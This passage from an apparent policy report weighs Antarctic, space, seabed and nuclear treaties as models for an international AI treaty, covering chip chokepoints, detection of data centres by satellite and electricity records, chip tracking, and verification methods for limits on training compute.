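Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, when a closed model reaches a new level of general ability, another developer publishes a model of similar general ability about four months later. ASML's customers wait more than a year for a machine after ordering it, so ending sales would take far longer to affect the chip supply than a new capability now takes to appear in an open-weight model.

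Controlling training can still be useful, because the developers of the best open-weight models also need thousands of chips. A treaty that covered them could stop them from training or publishing a model above the threshold. The four-month lag shows how quickly capabilities spread when no such rule exists. But a treaty could do nothing about models already published, and one developer outside it could supply everyone else.

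### A controlled material instead of a place

The compute reply answers the premise about access points, at least for the training of the most advanced models. A handful of companies could deny nearly everyone the chips needed for that training, which is more control than any treaty body has over Antarctica or orbit. But the reply gives up the comparison between AI and places.

Unlike a treaty that governs a place, a rule on chips applies to an object wherever it goes, including inside a sovereign state, and officials have to track chips from manufacturer to owner. The Antarctic Treaty does not regulate who may buy an icebreaker, and the Outer Space Treaty does not regulate the sale of rocket engines. The nearest existing system covers nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how states use uranium and plutonium on their own territory, and exporters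 supply these materials only under those checks.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor the largest training projects, together with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article III of that treaty lets states export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if the material is under IAEA safeguards. Under the chips agreement, countries would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that accepted the AI agency's oversight and met its standards.

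Under the seabed regime, a company similarly accepts reviews and a sponsoring state's supervision in return for a contract from the Authority. An AI regime could borrow those procedures, with a government sponsoring a developer's access to chips. But the Authority can grant contracts only because states agreed that nobody owns the seabed. Chips belong to whoever buys them, so an AI agency would have to get its power from the countries that export them.

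The AI Frontiers critics recommend the Law of the Sea Convention as a better model than nuclear safeguards. They group it with agreements for managing the safe use of capabilities that are "widely available to states and individuals". That description fits the Convention's rules on shipping, which apply to thousands of vessels from every country, but not its rules for the Area, where very few companies can operate. Their suggestion therefore supports borrowing from the law of the sea but not from its regime for the deep seabed.

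### How chips compare with nuclear material

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Besides disputing the premises about visibility, uses and firms, critics in this literature object that AI is intangible software and that governments don't agree on how dangerous it is. Controlling chips answers the software objection better than the others.

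| | Nuclear material and equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use item | One to three companies at many steps |
| Detection at borders | Radiation can give material away | No radiation |
| Useful life | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | A few years |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium for a first bomb | Falls as training methods improve |
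| Product | Enriched uranium, which nobody can copy | Model weights, which anyone who has them can copy |
| Civilian uses | Mainly power, medicine and research | Nearly every industry |

Belfield concludes from the number of suppliers that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the range of 6 to 59 makers refers to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as specialised machine tools, not to fissile material itself. His point about equipment stands, since someone seeking such tools can try many more sellers than someone seeking EUV machines.

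The critics at AI Frontiers claim the opposite, that AI has no input that exporters can withhold as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. They describe nuclear technology as dependent on finite raw materials found in few places. But many countries have uranium ore, and the difficult part is enriching it. Control over enrichment rests on technology and machines, much as control over chips does. Countries have also evaded it, for instance North Korea, which Sastry and colleagues say built up its programme partly through illegal networks. The two regimes therefore differ in degree, though by a lot, because chips have a far bigger legitimate market in which to hide an illegal sale.

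Sastry and colleagues note that a chip resembles a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and that a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The counterpart of enriched uranium is therefore the set of weights a data centre produces, not the chips, as the slogan "chips are the new uranium" suggests. Stolen weights, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied repeatedly, and the theft is harder to notice because the owner still has the original.

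Secrets also leaked from nuclear programmes, but a stolen bomb design was never enough, because the thief still needed the material. A model's weights already contain the results of training, which is the expensive step. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, and it limits what safeguards on chips could achieve. They could control who first trains a model, but governments would also need rules on publication and very good security at the developers to control who has it afterwards.

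The amount inspectors need to look for also differs. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the quantity from which a state might make a bomb. That figure follows from physics and has barely needed attention for decades, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit on chips. The agency would have less old stock to worry about, because most chips from 2026 will probably have failed or been scrapped by the late 2030s, whereas plutonium from the 1950s is still dangerous.

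The AI Frontiers critics also observe that even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A state with slightly worse chips gets slightly worse AI, so it has less reason to make concessions for the best ones. They accept that this could change if a future system gave its owner a lasting lead, but they consider such a system unproven. If they are right, Belfield's main incentive, access to the latest chips, would be weaker than access to nuclear technology was in the 1960s. But the long queue for ASML's machines suggests that chipmakers, at least, expect buyers to keep paying a great deal for the best chips.

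### Inspectors and suppliers

Even if chips were exactly like uranium, an AI agency would have only the IAEA's limited powers. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that the IAEA can inspect sites and report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and close monitoring. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying.

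Belfield rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed and says that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Both accounts can be true, since the Iranian case suggests that inspections can work as long as the major powers support the bargain behind them. An AI agency would depend on the same support. The IAEA also needed time. It started work in 1957, but its standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s.

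Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear comparison expect the wrong thing from it. Most of the works she reviewed use the nuclear regime to describe strategic problems more precisely, to widen the range of options that people take seriously, or to learn from failures, rather than as a template. One failure that bears directly on chips is the Baruch Plan, the American plan for atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected in 1946. It would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. According to one of the studies in the review, Moscow thought the plan was designed to make American dominance permanent. The same study holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them.

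Belfield's plan shares some features with the Baruch Plan. The companies at the narrowest steps of chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and he expects the agency to consist at first of American allies, without China. He defends this by arguing that China is already cut off from the best chips, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. A Chinese negotiator might reply that the group could withdraw the offer at any time, which gives China good reason to keep building its own factories.

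When the Antarctic and space treaties were negotiated, the Soviet Union could reach both places without American permission. It had its own ships and stations in Antarctica in 1959 and its own rockets in 1967. Because each side could get there without the other, each had something to gain from the other's restraint. By contrast, the chokepoint in the chip industry lets one side exclude the other, which is useful for export controls but may be an obstacle to a treaty. If China learns to make advanced chips on its own, the United States will lose that power, and the two countries will be closer to the position from which the earlier rivals negotiated.

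## Whether the activity can be seen

Governments are unlikely to give up large training runs unless they can find out whether their rivals have done the same. The critics' fourth premise is that governments cannot find this out, because nobody can see AI activity from outside. "Seeing" an activity can mean finding out that a site exists, telling whether it is active, or telling what it is doing. A satellite image may show a new building but not whether the machines inside are running. Electricity records may show that they are running, but not what they are calculating.

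### Inspection in Antarctica

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each Consultative Party name observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may inspect any station and its equipment, and any ship or aircraft that is loading or unloading in Antarctica. The Consultative Parties may also observe any area from the air.

William Muntean, a former American diplomat who led an inspection in 2020, wrote a history of these rights, *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He writes that American negotiators insisted on each country's right to inspect alone because they had found it difficult to organise inspections with several countries during the Korean War. They also wanted practice at a time when Moscow was refusing inspections in other arms-control talks. The lead American negotiator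 told the Senate that Antarctica would provide experience of how international inspection works in detail.

Antarctic stations are fairly easy to find. There are about 80, mostly on the coast, where ships can resupply them, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* Building one takes years. China started its newest station, Qinling, in 2017 and opened it in February 2024. Australian and American inspectors both visited the construction site in early 2020.

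Finding out what happens inside an Antarctic station requires a visit, and visits are rare. The Antarctic Treaty's Secretariat counted 60 inspections from the treaty's entry into force to early 2024, about one a year, although a single inspection can cover many sites. Britain's eight inspections covered 138 sites in total. The states with territorial claims mostly inspect the areas they claim, and CSIS reports that Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else.

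Some Antarctic stations go decades without an inspection. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* records that when Australian observers visited the French station Dumont d'Urville in December 2023, nobody had inspected it since 1995. Russia's Molodezhnaya station had no ground inspection from 1983 to 2020, though Australia observed it from the air in 2010. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, add that inspectors have never visited some facilities, mainly because of cost and weather. They recommend more aerial observation, which would also help countries with few ships and planes.

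Inspections are also rarely a complete surprise. In 2020 the American team gave the stations about 36 hours' notice, partly as a courtesy and partly because arriving unexpectedly in Antarctica can be dangerous. That would be enough time to hide a crate of weapons, but not a missile launcher or a runway.

The American team had access to every part of the three stations it visited and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty allows as long as their work is peaceful.

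The United States didn't inspect again until January 2026, when officials made an unannounced visit to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in East Antarctica's Larsemann Hills. Muntean calls this the 16th American inspection in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026), although his article for CSIS had already counted 17 two years earlier. The other parties welcomed the American report at their meeting in May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué*.

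Governments have been less reliable about the advance notice the treaty also requires. Only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting. China filed none from 2017 to 2022. Almost no government reports its military personnel and equipment, though the treaty requires it. At their May 2026 meeting, the parties adopted a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the reporting system.

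Antarctic inspectors can rule out a hidden missile base, but even a thorough visit may not rule out military uses of civilian equipment. For example, an antenna that collects weather data from satellites can also serve a navigation system that guides missiles. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, argues that China's Antarctic facilities play an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space.

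### Orbit, the Moon and the ocean floor

The easiest thing to learn about an object in space is that it exists. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track tens of thousands of orbiting objects, down to about the size of a grapefruit in low orbits. States that have joined the 1976 registration convention must also report each satellite's orbit and general function to the UN, though the stated function can be as vague as "scientific research".

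It is harder to tell what a satellite is doing. Other countries can observe it changing orbit or sending radio signals, but they have no right to examine it. The Outer Space Treaty gives countries the right to visit only stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and no country has ever used that right.

This gap affects the treaty's best-known rule, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit, and linked the work to a satellite Russia launched in 2022. Russia denied this and said the satellite was testing electronics. Other governments could see the satellite's unusual orbit but could not look inside it. Countries therefore have to rely on their own intelligence and on trust to judge whether others are complying with the ban.

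Seabed mining is also only partly visible. Other ships and satellites can see the vessel at the surface, but the collecting machine works four or five kilometres below it. The International Seabed Authority relies mainly on annual reports from its contractors, which a commission of experts reviews. Contractors must also let the Authority's inspectors aboard their ships, but the Authority has no permanent inspectorate. Its members are still negotiating one as part of the mining rules.

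The Authority therefore learns what a contractor does mainly from the contractor, though other people on board can fill some of the gaps. In 2022, waste water and sediment spilled from a ship into the Pacific during a trial for Nauru Ocean Resources, and a leaked video made the spill public.

None of the three regimes makes all activity visible to outsiders. Activity is easiest to see in Antarctica because inspectors may go anywhere and there are few enough sites for them to visit.

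### What satellites and electricity records reveal about data centres

The largest AI data centres are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch's researchers find such sites through publicly available building permits, company documents and satellite images.

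*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had located the data centres that house 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so this figure is not an estimate of how many chips a government could find. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work with the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examine how small a data centre could be before inspectors could no longer expect to find it.

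Whether a large AI data centre can be seen by satellite depends mostly on its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to be removed. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, yet it could fit into 2,000 square metres. Buildings of that size rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

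A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four that were smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures the capacity of different chips against one H100. They acknowledge that this limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think a government might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

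The limit in the treaty determines how much a hidden site matters. The next table uses the speed that the MIRI draft assumes for an H100, about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The power column is based on 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip, including servers and cooling.

| H100s at the site | Power | Appearance from above | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
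| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | A container with air conditioning | 116 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing unusual | 2 years | 198 years |

Satellites would do much of the monitoring for a ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips would probably escape notice, but on its own it would need more than three years to complete a run that large. Under the MIRI draft, which sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same site could reach the limit in only 12 days. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would take even 10,000 chips more than three years.

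A high limit is therefore much easier to check, but it allows more dangerous models. The advantage also shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take only 10<sup>24</sup> after about four years, and satellites would no longer be enough to check the limit.

The MIRI draft sets its limit for undeclared clusters at 16 chips, and satellites cannot detect a cluster that small. The chips alone draw about 11 kW, as much as some home chargers for electric cars. The Colossus 2 data center has capacity for more than 80,000 times as much power.

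Electricity records can help show whether a site is active. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, whereas a busy data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. But so do metal smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw hundreds of megawatts. Smaller sites are even harder to identify, because millions of commercial customers use about as much power as 100 AI chips. The records are also useful only if the electricity company shares them, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

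Images and electricity records do not reveal what a data centre's chips are calculating. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same as one that answers customers' questions. Training and answering questions can produce different patterns in power use, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the patterns would be difficult to recognise if a government was trying to disguise its training runs. Temporary access to the data centre's code would make this easier, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like on those machines.

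### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

In a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and advances in training across several sites may let many small data centres work as one, so inspectors looking for a single large site could miss the run. Chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate, because every training run needs them. Inspectors could also count them at the few factories that make them.

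Tracking chips also makes it easier to search for hidden ones. If inspectors record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre, a secret site can use only chips bought before the treaty began or diverted afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, if the tracking works, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when they join the treaty.

Searching for hidden chips would be a large task. According to Epoch's figures, known companies own about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them small firms that researchers could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million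 H100s could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in little more than a day. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, but a million chips could still form more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

The problem should shrink as the old chips wear out, but more efficient training would mean that fewer missing chips are enough to pose a danger. Whether tracking succeeds therefore depends on whether the old chips wear out faster than training becomes more efficient.

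Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden chips are the most likely reason a treaty would fail. Controls on new chips still work at low thresholds because the supply chain is so narrow, and monitoring of declared sites still works because it covers each chip individually. But inspectors who cannot find hidden chips can monitor only what governments choose to declare. Yet the eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring declared sites. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include satellites.

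### Checking a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. Most methods for this don't exist yet in a form that rival governments could trust. Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that the vast majority of these methods would take years of research, and in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions as proposed but not finalised.

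| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspection | That declared chips are where the owner says | Usable now, with physical access |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Basic versions possible; weak against a state |
| Monitoring built into chips | What a chip is running, or that it stays within set limits | In development |
| Network limits | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
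| Records and recomputation | That chips did the work the owner declared | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Almost anything, if someone knows and talks | Usable now |

Under a chip registry, inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips, record their serial numbers and install cameras to check that none leave. This is the method closest to Antarctic practice, and Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start immediately. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose extending the registry back to the factory. A registry can reveal that a declared chip has gone missing, but not whether undeclared chips exist or what the declared ones are computing.

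A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering the timed questions that Belfield describes. Inspectors wouldn't need to enter the data centre, and the owner would reveal only the chip's general location. The weak point is the secret key stored in the chip and used to sign its answers, because someone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. In late 2025, Nvidia demonstrated software for locating its chips, but customers decide whether to install it. Optional software may help a company find stolen chips, but it is not enough for a treaty, which has to work even when the owner is cheating.

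Researchers have proposed attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, in a casing that would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for later checks, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. It could compare the memory's contents with what the owner declared, without revealing the owner's code to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If such a processor worked, it would come closest to showing what a data centre is doing. But both sides would have to trust the processor's design and the factory that made it, and old chips without one would need another kind of monitoring.

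Some recent Nvidia chips already have a related feature that lets only approved code run and hides the data even from the machine's owner. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights and to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

**Network limits.** Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging the weight corrections each has calculated. For a model with a trillion weights, one exchange at a byte per weight is a terabyte. Answering users' questions needs far less communication, because only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

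If a group of chips produces 100,000 word fragments per second, at four bytes each, a connection just large enough to carry that text would take 29 days to send a terabyte. A training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, which makes this one of the less intrusive options.

But each group can still train a model by itself. On the assumptions used above, 128 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 90 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 25 years. Capping groups at this size would therefore enforce a high limit quite well, but not the MIRI draft's limit. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with less communication, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time. The limits would not prevent anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists.

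A data centre's owner would keep a record of everything its chips did, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 280,000 of them, or 3.9%, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's time to rule out such a run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be much harder to leave out of the records because it would occupy the whole site for nearly four months.

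The owner could also disguise a forbidden run as permitted work, so inspectors would rerun a random sample of the recorded work and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one false one is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 3.9% of the records are false, a sample of 80 gives a chance of about 96%.

This calculation assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it. In practice, the same program can give slightly different results on different machines, and inspectors would have to distinguish these harmless differences from fraud. They would also need the owner's code and data, and a computing site that both sides believe is safe from the other's spying. Scher and Thiergart call such a site "a tall order".

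**Whistle-blowers and intelligence.** Employees can report things that no instrument measures, such as an order to leave a project out of the records. Scher and Thiergart consider whistle-blower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and point to strong precedents. An opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. But a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance, because a small project has few people who could talk, and in some countries they would risk prison or worse. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may also refuse to show others its evidence.

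### How much access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than this list might suggest, because they think inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to enter a data centre, read its code and question its staff need fewer special chips. But that access also exposes commercial and military secrets, so governments and companies may refuse it.

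Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control declared data centres, partly because, as a last resort, inspectors who can't establish what a group of chips is doing can have it switched off and check that it stays off. This is much easier than checking what running chips are doing, since a chip that draws no power is not training anything, but the owner loses the use of the chips. Switching chips off might suit a treaty meant to halt AI development, as MIRI wants, but one that allows ordinary commercial AI and prevents only the most dangerous projects would need the more difficult checks.

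They also consider only whether the technology could work, and leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. In Antarctica, each Consultative Party may send its own inspectors to any other's station, so it doesn't have to rely on the government that runs the station. Most AI data centres are in the countries most likely to suspect each other, and an American inspector would need Beijing's permission to enter one in China. Governments could grant that right in a treaty. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in Antarctica in 1959, although it was resisting them on its own territory. Press and McGee credit the Antarctic provisions with helping to prepare the way for the more intrusive inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

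### What AI matches and what it doesn't

Outsiders can see AI activity at the largest data centres. Researchers using public records and satellite images can find these sites about as reliably as governments can find an Antarctic station. If electricity companies cooperate, outsiders can usually also tell that a large site is active.

Governments can safely overlook a hut in Antarctica because nobody could run a military base from it. But if an AI treaty sets a low limit, they cannot safely overlook a hundred chips in a shipping container, because those chips could complete a forbidden run in about four months.

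It is also largely right about activity at a known site. An inspector who finds explosives at an Antarctic station has strong evidence of a violation, but an inspector in a data centre sees the same racks and cables whatever the chips are calculating. Antarctic inspectors have a milder version of this problem with antennas and other equipment that has military uses. At an AI data centre the problem affects nearly everything on the site, and inspectors cannot reliably solve it until some of the methods above are ready.

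Long gaps between inspections matter little in Antarctica because a forbidden base would take years to build and would still be there when inspectors arrived. By contrast, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in little more than a day, and someone could copy the resulting file and remove it before the next visit. An AI treaty could adopt the Antarctic inspectors' right to go anywhere, but it would also need to keep cameras, instruments or inspectors at any site that could finish a forbidden run between visits.

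## Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

The critics' fifth premise is that nobody can tell AI's permitted uses from its forbidden ones, so no treaty could allow some and ban others. Even constant monitoring of a data centre would not show what a model trained there is for.

A technology is dual-use if it has both military and civilian applications. Almost every technology qualifies, including ships, rockets and chemicals. States have still agreed limits on the military use of all three, so some overlap between military and civilian uses is tolerable. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the most systematic account of how much. Its theory starts from an earlier argument about the disadvantages of inspections for the state that admits the inspectors.

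### The cost of letting inspectors in

Rivals rarely agree to limit an arms race, though they should want to, since it costs both sides money and often leaves neither ahead. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019) answer that a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access, but often refuses because the visitors would also learn things they could use in a war. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

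In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and the rival notices a success at once. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. The attempt costs *k*, and success would bring a gain of *G*. An agreement saves the two states the cost of an arms race or a war, and *S* is the value of that saving. If we ignore the fact that future gains count for less than present ones, an agreement can hold when

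[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is what the state risks losing if it cheats, and the right side is what it expects to gain. If λ and τ are both 0.1, cheating is detected 19% of the time. Inspectors who raise τ to 0.8 increase this to 82%, which makes cheating much less attractive. But admitting inspectors also worsens the inspected state's prospects in a war. If those prospects worsen enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. Sometimes any level of access high enough to deter cheating is too high to be safe, so no agreement is possible.

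Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing his weapons programmes but also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

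Britain had similar worries between the world wars and opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material had become. The naval powers did limit battleships, which foreign spies could count without inspections.

The trade-off hardly arises in Antarctica, where a visitor to a research station learns little about a country's armed forces.

### Two measures of dual use

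Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts when the trade-off will be severe. It uses two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether engineers develop the military and civilian versions separately, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a fermentation tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

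Inspections give away more secrets when a technology is highly integrated, meaning that it is widely used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns about nuclear technology and little else, while an inspector at a drone factory may learn how a country makes drones of every kind. Integration tends to rise as a technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses.

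| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed limits, with varying kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: most states accepted intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: the great powers agreed limits in 1922 and 1930 and relied on their own intelligence to check them | Cyber weapons: states have considered limits but agreed none |

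Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where inspectors would need to look closely to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, but governments would find that much access too risky to allow.

### The evidence from 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these moved from one cell to another over time and are counted twice, making 29 cases. Each case is one technology during a certain period, and it may include several negotiations or none. *Dual Use Deception* rates 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

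No case contradicts the theory, but this is limited support because Vaynman and Volpe coded the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Their summary mentions no attempt to limit motor vehicles, so that case is little help in explaining why negotiations fail.

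Biotechnology does have a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as moderate support for their argument because it has serious verification problems. It also shows that governments can agree to a ban in the dead zone if they accept one without checks.

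Permitted and forbidden uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspections of missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for both purposes. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

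Coe and Vaynman instead attribute that success to satellites having become good enough to monitor the missiles. Their paper suggests that better instruments can make an agreement possible, while the other paper, which Vaynman also co-wrote, suggests that states can make it possible by building and siting the technology differently. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is unclear from the missile talks alone which mattered more.

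### Space before and after 1970

Space technology moved the other way, from the easiest cell to the dead zone, while the Outer Space Treaty was in force, so space is the most useful case for judging whether a treaty works because of the place it covers.

Between 1957 and 1970, outsiders could usually tell what a satellite was for. Many spy satellites flew over the poles, so each pass covered new ground as the Earth turned beneath them. The United States had to launch its own from California, while NASA launched many of its scientific missions from Florida. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst reported that anyone who knew the signs could identify most Soviet spacecraft from public information. Nobody could quickly turn a weather satellite of that period into a weapon. Satellites also had few uses. The military ones mainly served the superpowers' nuclear forces, and the civilian ones were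 mostly for science.

American officials accepted a treaty without verification, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. They had considered inspecting launches but feared that Moscow would then ask to inspect the launches of American spy satellites. They also thought cheating was unlikely, since ballistic missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively than bombs in orbit could, and that only a large number of such bombs would upset the military balance.

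Both conditions changed in the 1970s. Space stations and the American Space Shuttle could approach and dock with other objects, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the Shuttle might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Armies and navies began to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies sold satellite services to shipping firms and surveyors.

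The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1978–79 the Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals in the early 1980s because it thought nobody could verify them. In a 1984 report to Congress, it explained that many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that inspecting them might expose sensitive information. A third round of talks in 1987–89 also failed, although in 1987 the two governments agreed to inspections of intermediate-range missiles.

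The superpowers agreed in 1967 but failed to agree in 1979, although space was no more owned, bounded or remote in one year than in the other. Its status as a place therefore can't explain the difference. This counts against the objection's assumption that the treaties succeeded because of features that places have and technologies lack.

But technology was not the only thing that changed. Some scholars blame the end of détente, the period of better superpower relations in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the two sides signed a missile agreement in June of that year. A stronger rival explanation is that the 1967 treaty banned weapons neither side wanted, whereas by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was testing anti-satellite weapons and had something to lose from a ban. Like the technological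 explanation, this one doesn't depend on anything particular to outer space.

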